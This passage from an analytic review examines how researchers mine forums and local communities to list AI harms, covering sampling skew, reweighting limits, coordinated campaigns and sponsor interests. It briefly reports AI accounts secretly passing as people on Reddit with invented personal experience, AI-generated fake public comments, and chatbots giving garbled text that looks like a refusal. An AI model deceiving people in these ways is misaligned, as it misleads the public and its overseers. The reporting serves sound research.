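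The method can still miss rare harms. Each cluster held at most ten submissions, so the two researchers read no more than 600 from each place, out of roughly 1,100 to 1,500 with explanations. They also dropped any type of harm that came up fewer than five times. The counts can't be used to rank harms, because the research team reviewed submissions every week, encouraged students to draw on their surroundings, and circulated examples to imitate or avoid. The work was also hard on the students. In Punjab, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of students used the service.

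*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) turned similar local knowledge into a test for chatbots that can read images. It has 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Each combines a short text with a picture, and neither is a problem on its own. For example, "Should I gift this?" becomes a problem when the picture shows a clock and the user is in a Chinese cultural setting, because the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral. Raters judge safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so an answer that recommends the clock is safe but inappropriate.

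To find out what made the prompts sensitive, the team started with written explanations from the raters and two categories, religious insensitivity and insensitivity to cultural norms. A language model sorted the explanations, labelled any that didn't fit as "Other", and gave its reasons. The team looked for themes in those reasons, added categories and repeated the process until fewer than 50 explanations were left over. This produced seven more categories:

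- legal and regulatory norms
- group discrimination, such as by caste
- linguistic nuance, as when an innocent word in one language is a slur in another
- sovereignty and national identity
- tensions between communities
- stereotyping
- local health and physical hazards

Students in PLACES chose "Other" when the form's options didn't fit, whereas in Pluralis a model assigned the label and the researchers worked from the reasons it gave. If the model wrongly put a taboo in an existing category, nobody would have noticed.

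It is also unclear how well the raters represent their countries. Singapore's were Malay and Tamil speakers, with no Chinese group, and nine of the project's own researchers rated the Korean-language answers. Raters in India, Pakistan and Taiwan agreed only moderately with one another (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.35 and 0.65). A bigger problem is that the software that grades chatbots on the full test missed roughly two-thirds of the violations that people found in the chatbots that break the rules least often, so a good grade is so far weak evidence that a chatbot follows the rules.

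### When local people only check the categories

*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covers ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Yoruba, but defines its categories top-down. Its ten categories draw on an existing benchmark, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the advice and writings of two experts on AI governance in Africa. The chatbot Grok 3 wrote scenarios for each country and category, then two safe and two unsafe requests for each scenario. Three native speakers from each country judged whether the scenarios were realistic and authentic. Native speakers also labelled each request as safe or unsafe and assigned it to a category.

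These checks can catch a scenario that no Nigerian would recognise. But the annotators had to choose from the ten categories, so they couldn't add a missing one. A taboo like fishing on a Tuesday would have been included only if Grok or one of the experts had thought of it.

One good reason to work this way is that shared categories make it possible to compare ten languages. Azime and colleagues also wanted to reduce how much disturbing material people had to handle, and the demand for counselling in Punjab suggests their concern was justified.

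The resulting training data has about 2,000 requests per language, each paired with a helpful answer or a refusal. A small filter trained on an expanded version of this data did about as well as models up to 30 times its size. Training a small chatbot, Tiny Aya Earth, on the requests and responses raised its F1 score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages from 75.5% to 86.8%. The researchers also found that chatbots sometimes answered dangerous requests in African languages with garbled text that looked like a refusal. A test that only checks whether the chatbot helped would count this as safe behaviour.

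No model scored above 60% at naming the right category, and "systematic risk" and "ethical risk" were often the hardest. Azime and colleagues take this as evidence that developers need to consult local experts. It could also mean that the two categories are too vague to apply consistently.

None of these projects got its examples, categories and verdicts all from the community.

| Project | Examples | Categories | Verdicts |
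|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard (Foo and Khoo) | Forum users | Company filters and government codes | Language models |
| Hidden Reddit rules (Kim and colleagues) | Reddit users | None, only scores for phrases | Moderators |
| PLACES (Rastogi and colleagues) | Students | Researchers, from students' explanations | Students, with supervisors checking |
| Pluralis (Parrish and colleagues) | Regional experts, raters and volunteers | Researchers and a language model, from raters' explanations | Local raters, then software |
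| AfriGuard (Azime and colleagues) | Grok 3, with native speakers checking | Company policies, a benchmark and two experts | Native speakers |

### Communities that approve of harm

Taking more from the community isn't always better, because some communities approve of harm. Members of r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit that Reddit has since banned, mocked fat people. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill, 2019) gives it as an example of a community that celebrates what others consider harmful. The paper also notes that "keep up the weight loss!" is kind in a dieting group and dangerous in a forum that promotes anorexia. A filter that learned its norms from the anorexia forum would let that message through and might block a plea to see a doctor.

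Jurgens and colleagues want filters to respect local norms, because a filter that ignores them deletes harmless posts and loses people's trust. But they also cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's warning that when a dominant group runs a public space, its norms about who may take part keep inequality going.

Ordinary religious and political norms are harder to judge than those of forums like r/fatpeoplehate, which most outsiders would reject. One harm that students reported in PLACES was an image of a Christian choir singing carols outside a mosque in Hyderabad. An image generator that refused to draw it might spare some people offence, but it would also treat Christians singing in public as a problem. In Pluralis, the category for legal norms includes breaches of government censorship, so a chatbot could lose marks for helping someone get around it.

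A possible safeguard is a set of minimum rights that local norms cannot override. Jurgens and colleagues recommend the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a just society gives people, such as being able to express emotion and to associate with others. They use it to describe what an online community should let its members do. A developer could also treat the list as a minimum, so that local norms can add protections but not remove them. This would rule out copying the norms of r/fatpeoplehate. It helps less in Hyderabad, where the singers and the worshippers could both appeal to their rights, and someone still has to decide what the minimum includes.

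Outside review could catch some of what a minimum standard misses. Jurgens and colleagues suggest working with platform administrators, policymakers, users and moderators, especially when a community's norms differ greatly from everyone else's. Review would be most useful if it included the people a community talks about, who often aren't members. Jurgens and colleagues don't say whose view should prevail when reviewers disagree. A company that selects its own reviewers can also pick people who agree with it.

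The most practical approach is to use communities to find potentially harmful content, but rely on other sources to decide what counts as harmful. A forum that promotes anorexia may be one of the best places to learn how people encourage each other to starve, and a developer can learn from it without sharing its views. LionGuard works this way. Its engineers learned slurs from a forum known for xenophobia, but took the rule against hateful content from other sources. If they had also copied the forum's norms, "ceca" might have passed as normal speech, so it was probably better that the forum's users had no say in the categories.

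This doesn't make officials and engineers the right people to decide, and some developers have instead trained models on principles that members of the public wrote. Whoever decides will face questions that discovering harms can't answer, such as how an image generator should respond when someone asks for a picture of a monitor lizard in an Indian house. It could refuse, add a warning, or just draw the lizard. Rastogi and colleagues leave that choice to developers and safety researchers.

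## Why the loudest concerns are not always the most common

The number of posts about a harm is the number of people worried about it, times the share of them who post, times the average number of posts each poster writes. A few people who post constantly can therefore make a rare worry look common, even if they are sincere and nobody has organised them.

Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 worry about harm X, and each posts about it 50 times. Another 400 worry about harm Y, but only 100 of them post about it, twice each. The other 580 worry about neither and post nothing.

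| | Harm X | Harm Y |
|---|---|---|
| People who worry | 20 | 400 |
| People who post | 20 | 100 |
| Posts | 1,000 | 200 |
| Share of posts | 83% | 17% |
| Share of authors | 17% | 83% |
| Share of population | 2% | 40% |

Ranking by number of posts puts X far ahead, although Y worries 20 times as many people. Counting authors instead corrects for people who post a lot and puts the two in the right order, and it is easy when every post carries a username. But it doesn't correct for people who never post. The 580 people with nothing to complain about are missing from the count, so both worries look more common than they are. The right order was also partly luck, because X would have had twice as many authors as Y if only 10 of the 400 people worried about Y had posted about it.

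In their Reddit study, Rowe and colleagues counted 8,477 posts about lost AI companions. The total alone doesn't show whether a few hundred people wrote them or nearly as many people as there were posts.

### How unequal posting is

Most research on this is about politics. According to *The Tip of the Iceberg* (Oswald, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), a small minority of very active users produces most political content across periods, platforms and cultures, while most users read and stay silent. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) attributes over 90% of political content to 10% of users. In a Pew poll before the 2020 US election, about 70% of social media users said they never or rarely posted about political or social issues, according to AEI's *The Twitter electorate isn't the real electors*.

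Heavy users' extra posts skew the results mainly because these users can hold different views from everyone else. In that poll, the 9% who talked about politics all the time tended to be strong Democrats or strong Republicans. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) found something similar among the volunteers who rate corrections to posts on X. The volunteers were fairly balanced politically as a group, but the most active were the most partisan, judging by whose posts they defended and attacked.

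Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024), in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*, argue that social media gives people a false idea of what others think, because the norms they see online are often more extreme than those offline. Researchers and politicians can make the same mistake. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, as reported by Iyer (2025) in *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, warns that distorted research findings could even affect the positions legislators take.

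The statistic that 3% of Reddit accounts produce 33% of the content often appears in this debate and is easy to misread. It comes from *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (Lee, Neumann and colleagues, 2025). Over 18 months, 3.1% of active accounts posted at least one comment that software rated as severely toxic, and those accounts wrote 33% of all comments, toxic or not. Part of the link between toxicity and volume is automatic, since someone who writes thousands of comments has more chances to write a toxic one. The 3.1% also depends on a strict threshold for toxicity. With the loosest threshold that Lee and colleagues tried, the share of accounts with at least one toxic comment rises to 33%.

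In one round of their survey, Americans guessed that accounts with a toxic comment wrote 38% of Reddit's content, which was close. They also guessed that 38% of accounts had posted such a comment, which was far too high. Researchers make the same mistake when they treat shares of posts as shares of people.

On Reddit, 1% of communities started 74% of conflicts, and fewer than 0.1% started 38%. Kumar, Hamilton and colleagues (2018) reported this in *Community Interaction and Conflict on the Web*, a study of 36,000 communities from January 2014 to April 2017. They counted a conflict when a member of one community posted a hostile link to a discussion in another, and more of that person's fellow members than usual then commented there.

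Some of this concentration was inevitable because there were only 1,809 conflicts. If they had started in communities at random, the busiest 1% would still have started about 22% of them. The actual share is more than three times that, so a few communities do start far more conflicts than chance would explain. This matters for mining because a harm that people fight over will attract more posts than one they quietly tolerate.

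None of these studies measured reports of AI harm, which may be spread more evenly across users than the posts they did measure. Someone whose coding assistant deletes their files might post about it only once. Anxiety about AI is more like a political opinion, because a person can post about it every day.

### Who is missing from Reddit

In 2025, 26% of US adults said they used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, and people under 30 were far more likely than older adults to use it, according to MediaPost's *It's A Social Dilemma*. The figures come from a Pew Research Center (2025) survey of 5,022 adults, who answered online, by post or by phone. Pew sampled addresses so that nearly every adult had a chance of being selected.

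About three-quarters of American adults are therefore missing from the data before anyone decides whether to post. This gap matters most for harms to older people. If criminals clone a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money, the grandson may be the one who posts about it, if anyone does.

### Why a huge sample doesn't help

It is tempting to think that 5.7 million posts must be enough to even out such differences. The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why size alone can't do this. The gap between the average in a sample and the true average in the population is always

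error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, σ (the standard deviation) measures how much people's answers vary, and ρ (the correlation) measures how closely a person's answer is related to whether they are in the sample. Random selection keeps ρ very close to zero, but nothing keeps it there when people select themselves.

Meng uses the 2016 US presidential election as an example. He supposes that the late polls combined reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. From a large election survey and the actual result, he estimates that the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and responding was about −0.005. In a tied race, that correlation would mean that 0.95% of Trump's supporters responded, compared with 1.05% of everyone else.

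The formula then gives an error of 0.005 × √(0.99 / 0.01) × 0.5, or about 0.025, so the polls would put Trump on 47.5% in a race tied at 50%. A random sample of just 400 people would typically be as accurate as all 2.3 million responses. The large sample also creates false confidence, which Meng calls the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." Someone who mistook the responses for a random sample would report a margin of error of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

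With a correlation of 0.05, which many researchers would call negligible, data on half of all eligible voters would be no more informative than 400 random responses. In the town of 1,000, the correlation between worrying and posting is about 0.39 for X and 0.33 for Y. By Meng's measure, the 120 authors provide about as much information on how common either worry is as one person picked at random. Judging by those authors, 17% of the town worries about X, but only 2% does.

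The correlation can't be calculated from the sample, because everyone in it responded. Meng could estimate it only because the true result of an election eventually becomes known. Researchers who mine posts about AI have no such result. They can still test how fragile a ranking is by calculating how much the posting rates for two harms would have to differ to reverse their order. If one harm has 50 times as many people posting about it as another, it is probably more common, but an ordinary difference in people's willingness to post could explain a twofold lead.

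### Reweighting and its limits

Pollsters usually deal with an unbalanced sample by reweighting it. If people over 60 are 25% of the population but only 5% of the sample, each of their answers counts five times, and everyone else's counts a little less. This works if, within each group, the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

Suppose the few people over 60 who post about AI on Reddit are mostly retired programmers who complain about coding assistants. Most people over 60 never post, and they worry about scams. Reweighting would count each complaint about coding assistants five times and still show almost nothing about scams. In this example, it would also make the error about a third larger if it did not reduce the correlation in Meng's formula.

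An experiment on Reddit suggests that people who post differ from silent people in ways that demographic groups don't capture. For *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment* (Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025), the researchers recruited 520 Americans through Reddit advertisements, put them in six private communities, and asked them to discuss 20 political issues over four weeks. Only 331 wrote anything, averaging about 17 comments each, and one person wrote 114.

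Because the researchers had surveyed everyone, they could compare the silent members with the active ones. They found no significant demographic differences between those who commented and those who only read, but silent members were more likely to find the discussion toxic, polarised and disrespectful. Among those who commented, however, the people who saw the group as toxic and polarised wrote the most. Men also commented more than others, as did people with a strong interest in politics.

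Weighting by age, sex and education would have done little to make up for the missing voices, because the silent members didn't stand out on any of these. Paying people $2 for each day they commented made participation somewhat more equal, but reminding them to be civil did not. The sample was mostly left-leaning and well educated, and the study is about politics, so it can't show how many people stay silent about AI harms. It does suggest who might, such as a user who is ashamed of depending on a chatbot and thinks a forum is likely to mock them.

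Weighting has failed even where researchers knew who their respondents were. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India with official records of first-dose COVID-19 vaccinations. Between May and September 2021, a non-random survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated vaccination by an average of 37%, even after weighting. A designed survey of about 2,700 people was off by 14%.

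Estimates of Reddit's audience may have the same problem. Verasight's *Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit* found that 45% of US adults used it in the summer of 2025, compared with Pew's 26%. Verasight weighted its results by age, race, sex, income, education and region, and gave a margin of error of 3.1 points. But it had recruited part of its panel through online advertising, and people who join that way probably spend more time online than others of the same age and education. Question wording may also explain some of the gap.

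Reddit data is harder to weight than either of these surveys, because most accounts don't give the user's age, sex or education. Researchers could use software to guess these traits from what users write, but its errors would carry over into the weights, and weighting may not help anyway.

### Is hostility to AI only a vocal minority?

People who like AI often say hostility to it online comes from a vocal minority. Woodbridge and O'Hare say in *Dream Machine* (2026), a book about AI in the creative industries, that the evidence overwhelmingly supports this. Woodbridge runs a studio that uses AI tools heavily, so he knows the subject well but also has a stake in the answer.

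A small group probably writes most of the hostile posts, since some people post far more than others. But that doesn't show that other people disagree with the group, because a much larger number may agree without posting. In the town of 1,000, only 100 people post about Y, and another 300 share their worry but say nothing.

Woodbridge and O'Hare cite Stanford's AI Index Report for 2025, in which a slim majority (55%) of people across 26 countries thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 52% in 2022. Someone can believe this and still be angry about a particular harm. Woodbridge and O'Hare also cite a 2024 YouGov poll in 17 markets, where nearly a third of consumers felt more positive about generative AI than a year earlier and 22% felt more negative. This measures how opinions changed, so it doesn't show whether people started out hostile or enthusiastic.

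Their other evidence is the horror film *Late Night with the Devil*, which did well at the box office in 2024 despite calls for a boycott over three AI-generated images. This shows that few people objected strongly enough to skip it, though those who saw it may still have disapproved of the images.

Their own book contains some of the strongest evidence against their claim. In the annual survey by the Game Developers Conference, the share of developers with a negative view of generative AI rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Only 7% had a positive view in 2026, although 36% used the tools. Game developers have been through heavy layoffs, and they are not typical of the public. But a researcher who found a lot of hostility on a game developers' forum would be wrong to attribute it to a few extreme users.

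Answers also depend on the exact question. Woodbridge and O'Hare report that 77% to 83% of gamers dislike the idea of AI-generated quests and dialogue, but that 60% are neutral about developers using AI if the game is good. In a YouGov poll they list, 45% of Australians said AI-generated advertisements would make them trust a brand less.

Opponents of AI can misuse numbers in the same way. When the British government consulted the public on copyright and AI, it received 11,514 responses. Among those who responded through its online portal, 88% wanted AI companies to have to license the work they use, while 3% supported the government's preferred option. Respondents chose to take part, and many probably had work to protect, so the 88% is good evidence of what concerned creators want but not of what the British public as a whole wants.

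On this evidence, people who would boycott anything made with AI are probably a minority, while dislike of particular uses is common. Neither the AI Index nor the YouGov polls can show whether this is true of a particular forum, because they didn't survey its members. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) used a more direct method to study r/politics. The researchers screened 550 people from a survey panel, found 218 active members of the subreddit, and asked those members about their political leanings. They then compared the answers with the leanings of the news sites linked in 50,000 of the subreddit's posts.

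The comparison is imperfect, because only 59% of the links had a rating and people on a paid survey panel are not a random sample of members. But the same approach would work well for AI harms. Researchers could ask members of r/replika, including those who read but never post, whether they had lost a companion and how badly it affected them, then compare the answers with the subreddit's posts.

### Where forums and other sources agree

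Skewed data can still show real trends. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) paid workers to label more than 8,000 paragraphs about AI or robots from 30 years of the *New York Times*. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. To find out whether this reflected wider opinion, Fast and Horvitz trained software on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". The trend on Reddit matched the one in the newspaper.

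Two sources can show the same trend even when both get the level wrong. If one in ten worried people posts, and that rate holds, the number of people posting doubles when the number of worried people doubles. But the rate may change. The share of US adults who use Reddit grew from 18% to 26% in four years, which could raise the number of complaints by 44% with no change in how often harm occurs. Dividing the number of complaints by the total number of posts about AI, as Fast and Horvitz did with articles, removes much of this effect.

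Fast and Horvitz checked only one concern on Reddit, and about a fifth of the posts that the software flagged in a test were false alarms. Reddit users also read and share newspaper articles, so the trend on Reddit may match the one in newspapers because users were reacting to the coverage. However, Fast and Horvitz mention opinion polls from 2015 and 2016 that also found growing fears about jobs and about AI as a threat to humanity, which makes it less likely that the trend existed only in the media.

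Job loss is one concern that is common in both forum posts and surveys. It is the largest subcategory of financial harm in the Reddit taxonomy, and 56% of game developers in the 2024 conference survey were anxious about future layoffs, though not all of these would be due to AI.

They also agree that artists worry about their work, but a ranking of harms can be misleading here. Intellectual property accounts for only 2% of the Reddit harm posts. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025), which compares public debate about AI art with a survey of about 250 artists, reports that 81% of those artists wanted developers to disclose in detail which images they train on. The survey was not representative of all artists. Still, a harm can rank low because few people are in a position to suffer it, even if most of those people are upset.

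In the same survey, about 61% of the artists saw AI as a threat to art workers, and 46% saw it as a positive development for art. These add up to more than 100%, so some artists must have held both views, and sorting people into supporters and opponents of AI would misrepresent them. Software that labels each post as positive or negative would probably capture only the view the artist happened to write about that day.

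### Why ranking suffers more than discovery

A harm's rank by number of posts can depend heavily on what share of the people affected write about it. If a harm affects 10,000 people and 1% of them write one post each, there will be 100 posts. If half of them did, there would be 5,000. That difference could move the harm from the bottom of a ranking to near the top, but 100 clear accounts are plenty to show that the harm exists.

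Mining a forum fails to uncover a harm when almost none of the people affected post there. Collecting more posts from the same forum would help little, so researchers would have to look elsewhere or ask people directly.

Skew can also hide concerns when researchers drop the less common concepts before building categories, as Rowe and colleagues did. At their average of nearly five concepts per post, someone who posts 50 times supplies about 245 mentions, compared with about five from someone who posts once. A few prolific users could therefore push their own concerns above the cutoff and a quieter group's below it. Ranking concepts by how many people mention them would largely prevent this, with almost no extra work.

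## Capture by organised campaigns and political factions

A few sincere people who post constantly can distort a mined harm list without meaning to. A company, lobby group or political movement could do it on purpose, and about 20,000 posts might be enough. One campaign sent roughly that many emails to an air-pollution agency in California in 2025.

Rowe and colleagues collected 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms, so another 20,000 would make up only about 3% of the total. But 20,000 is more than twice the 8,477 posts in their category for grief over lost AI companions. If all 20,000 described the same harm, that harm would rank 19th among the narrower categories, just ahead of wrongful account bans and AI addiction. A harm could get onto the list with far fewer posts, since the smallest category has 1,324.

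Capture occurs when a group gains influence over the list of harms out of proportion to its numbers or to the harm it suffers. It can involve fake posts, but it can also happen without any posts.

### Where a list is vulnerable

A group can start by influencing which sources are chosen. The Google team dropped subreddits with fewer than 60 sufficiently long posts in May and June 2026, then chose from the rest by their share of harm posts. If an activist had started a subreddit and posted one long complaint about AI there every day of those two months, it might have qualified with a harm share close to 100%. Nobody outside the team could have known the rule then, but it is public now, and the team want others to rerun their method.

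The people who run a forum can also delete complaints, which researchers may then never see. The team's first 90 subreddits included r/replika and an official forum for the same companion app, r/replikaofficial.

The most obvious weakness is that a campaign could skew the results by posting in large volumes. Rowe and colleagues call the posts they studied "organic", but they don't describe limiting posts per author, removing duplicates or screening for bots.

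A campaign can also influence how the software names and merges categories. If thousands of posts repeat one phrase, the model may use it to name the harm. Names can favour one side even without a campaign. One Reddit category, with 24,513 posts, is called "False-Positive Content Moderation and Over-Censorship", and its definition covers filters that block harmless requests. People whose requests were dangerous would probably complain in similar words, so a child-safety group reading these posts might conclude that some of the filters had worked.

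Finally, whoever pays for the study can decide which categories to act on. If a company fixes its billing but ignores its effect on users' mental health, even an accurate list of harms has not helped with the mental health problem.

### The South Coast emails

The closest documented example of a flooded public comment process comes from air quality regulation, not AI. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against two rules on home heating. The rules would have set manufacturers rising sales targets for electric heaters and charged them fees on gas ones. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing them, while most items on its agenda get fewer than ten comments.

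GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished *Los Angeles Times* investigation, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules.

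Agency staff found some of the emails odd. Several came from a single CiviClick address but seemed to be from different people, and one thanked the agency's head for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about it.

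| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CiviClick's platform produced over 20,000 emails | Agency records and the company's own statements | Established |
| Some people never agreed to the emails in their names | Three of the five people who replied | Credible for those three, but nobody knows how many others there were |
| AI wrote the emails | CiviClick advertises AI tools for writing custom letters | The company's chief executive denies using them in this campaign |
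| The gas industry paid | The client list of Klink's lobbying firm | Unproven; Klink has not said who paid |
| The emails changed the result | Agency insiders' opinions and board members' remarks | Plausible but unproven |

Three of the five people who replied said they hadn't agreed, but with such a small sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Even that range assumes that the five were typical of everyone the agency contacted. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people, so 20,000 emails would be a response rate of about 4%. Many of the senders could therefore be real people who clicked on a link and approved a message.

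The emails' effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, by someone who watched the meeting, says that many board members mentioned concerned citizens when they explained their votes. But nearly 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge them in court. The result would have been reversed if two members had voted the other way, so the emails could have decided it by persuading only two members. Environmental groups asked state and local prosecutors to investigate, but no formal investigation had begun when Takemura wrote.

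Regulators in the San Francisco area were considering a rule to replace gas water heaters. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters appearing to come from worried residents. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company. Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the same period, though neither has said what the money was for. Agency staff recommended delaying the rule by a year.

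Fake comments predate chatbots and can come from both sides of a debate. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, or about 50 cents each. Marketing firms were supposed to get people's consent by offering them prizes, but mostly fabricated the consent. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting net neutrality under invented names.

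### Accounts run by AI

Language models can write thousands of messages that all look different, which removes one of the easiest ways to spot such campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), on influence campaigns in Africa, distinguishes between simple botnets, fake personas that people direct, and "swarms" of AI accounts that coordinate with little human involvement. A person who uses a chatbot to manage many accounts could flood a harm list even without a swarm.

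A University of Zurich team has shown that AI accounts can pass as people on Reddit. In 2024 and 2025, the team secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a debating forum. The accounts posted more than 1,000 comments, and some claimed relevant personal experience, such as working as a trauma counsellor. Members found out only after the researchers told the moderators. Mining forums for harms depends on first-person stories like these being true.

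It is hard to tell how much of Reddit is AI-written. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, ran a detector on nine million long comments posted on 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024. They counted a comment as AI-written only if the detector gave that a probability of at least 99%. AI text was rare overall but reached 8.5% of comments on r/teenagers in one month, while it never exceeded 1.3% on r/politics. A small share of users often posted much of the AI text.

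The share may have grown since then. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports April to June 2026 figures from Pangram, which sells AI detectors. Pangram classified 3% of Reddit posts of 50 to 250 words, and 13% of longer ones, as entirely AI-generated. The figures cover posts that Pangram's browser extension scanned, which may not be typical. If the same rates applied to the Google team's 575,000 posts, about 17,000 to 75,000 would be AI-written.

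*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) found that AI-written comments grew no faster in communities where people look for information than in comparison communities. This is some evidence against a flood of AI text in help forums, but it does not show how common AI-written comments are in either group.

AI-written posts can be genuine. Someone whose AI agent deleted their files may ask a chatbot to help describe what happened, just as people do with complaints to regulators. A detector can at best identify how someone wrote a post, which doesn't show whether the harm occurred or whether an organiser was behind the post.

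There seems to be no documented case of anyone capturing an AI harm list with fake or coordinated posts. This is only mildly reassuring, because such a case would be hard to detect. The South Coast staff could write to the people named on the emails, but researchers usually don't know who is behind a Reddit username and have ethical reasons not to find out. Campaigners also had little to gain until recently, but they will have a much better reason to try if companies start to base filters and training on mined lists.

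### Factions that disagree about the harm

Political factions can change a harm list by changing what its categories mean, even without fake posts. For example, right-leaning and left-leaning American news outlets both accuse AI of discrimination, but they often mean opposite things.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires US agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It presents "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as a threat to reliable AI, and one of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. A civil rights group would more likely start with facial recognition software that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Both are real failures, but they differ greatly in severity, and fixing one would not fix the other.

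The administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended that the standards agency NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its AI risk framework. Li, Ma and colleagues used that framework to classify complaints about chatbots on Reddit. Researchers who take their categories from such a framework will have no category for a harm that a government has removed from it, however many posts they collect.

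A list meant for discovery should keep categories that the government of the day dislikes, including ones that its supporters complain about and its opponents dismiss. Supporters of the order could reply that progressive academics and technology workers captured these lists first, and that an elected government is entitled to correct them. A government can decide what it wants to buy, and voters can punish it for choosing badly, but winning an election is not evidence about whom AI has harmed.

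Politics also affects how people label posts. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) asked Americans to rate how toxic posts were and compared the ratings with the annotators' beliefs. Conservative annotators, and those who scored higher on a measure of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A research team could therefore change its results by recruiting different annotators, even if everyone followed the same instructions.

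Language models can also show partisan bias when they replace human annotators. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, used language models to repeat an earlier experiment in which people judged whether political statements were positive or negative. When the statements came with a party's name, the models' judgements shifted with the party. The people had shown bias only towards extreme parties, but the models also showed it towards centre-left and centre-right parties.

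Researchers who mine forums can test whether party names affect the harm labels by swapping "Democrat" and "Republican" in a sample of posts. They can also hide the subreddit's name from the model, although this may make some posts harder to understand.

It is hard to choose sources neutrally. The Google team's first 90 subreddits included r/antiAI and r/artisthate, which exist partly to oppose AI. These are sensible places to look for complaints, and their members may have suffered real losses. But members of such a group share slogans and arguments, so a thousand similar posts from one group are weaker evidence of how common a harm is than a thousand from unrelated forums.

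### When the sponsor makes the product

Google makes Gemini, one of the chatbots that Reddit users complain about, and its researchers used a version of Gemini to sort the complaints. Nothing in the study suggests that the researchers hid criticism of Google, but several of the study's design choices suit a company better than a regulator.

The model answered six questions about each post, but none was about which product or company was responsible, so the resulting categories can't show whose products attract the most complaints. Li and colleagues made that comparison for seven chatbots. Rowe and colleagues say they wanted to find harms that occur across products. That is a reasonable aim, but a consumer agency would probably have recorded the company's name first.

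The researchers also say that, as AI safety researchers, they focused on harms that better design could address, and that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised different ones. The job-loss category has 24,336 posts, nearly three times as many as companion grief, but of the two, only companion grief became one of the study's three case studies. The team chose the case studies to illustrate different patterns of growth, so this isn't evidence that they avoided job losses, but it does show how much a reader's impression of the harms depends on the team's interests.

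Companies also have good reason to do this work because they can fix the problems they find. Rowe and colleagues suggest that product safety teams could run the method continuously on forums about their own products. But a company might keep the results private and act only on complaints that threaten its sales. If it published the categories and what it did about each, outsiders could at least see what it had chosen to ignore.

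Companies can also benefit from publicising the harms of their rivals' products. In 2022, the *Washington Post* reported that Meta had paid a consulting firm, Targeted Victory, to turn Americans against TikTok. The firm placed opinion pieces and letters in local newspapers and promoted stories about dangerous trends on the app. An AI company could do the same to a competitor, and researchers who mine the news would then count the articles as evidence of harm.

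Much of the industry's spending on public opinion is more open than astroturfing. Leading the Future, a political group that launched in 2025 with over $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, campaigns against strict regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports more safeguards. Political advertising can still change which harms people worry about and the words they use for them, and those words may later appear in forum posts that look spontaneous.

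### The users who brought back GPT-4o

The campaign to save GPT-4o shows how hard it can be to tell capture from a report of real harm. OpenAI removed the model in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers within days, after users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers the English posts on X with that hashtag from 6 to 14 August. Only 381 accounts wrote the 1,482 posts, and ten of them wrote 28%.

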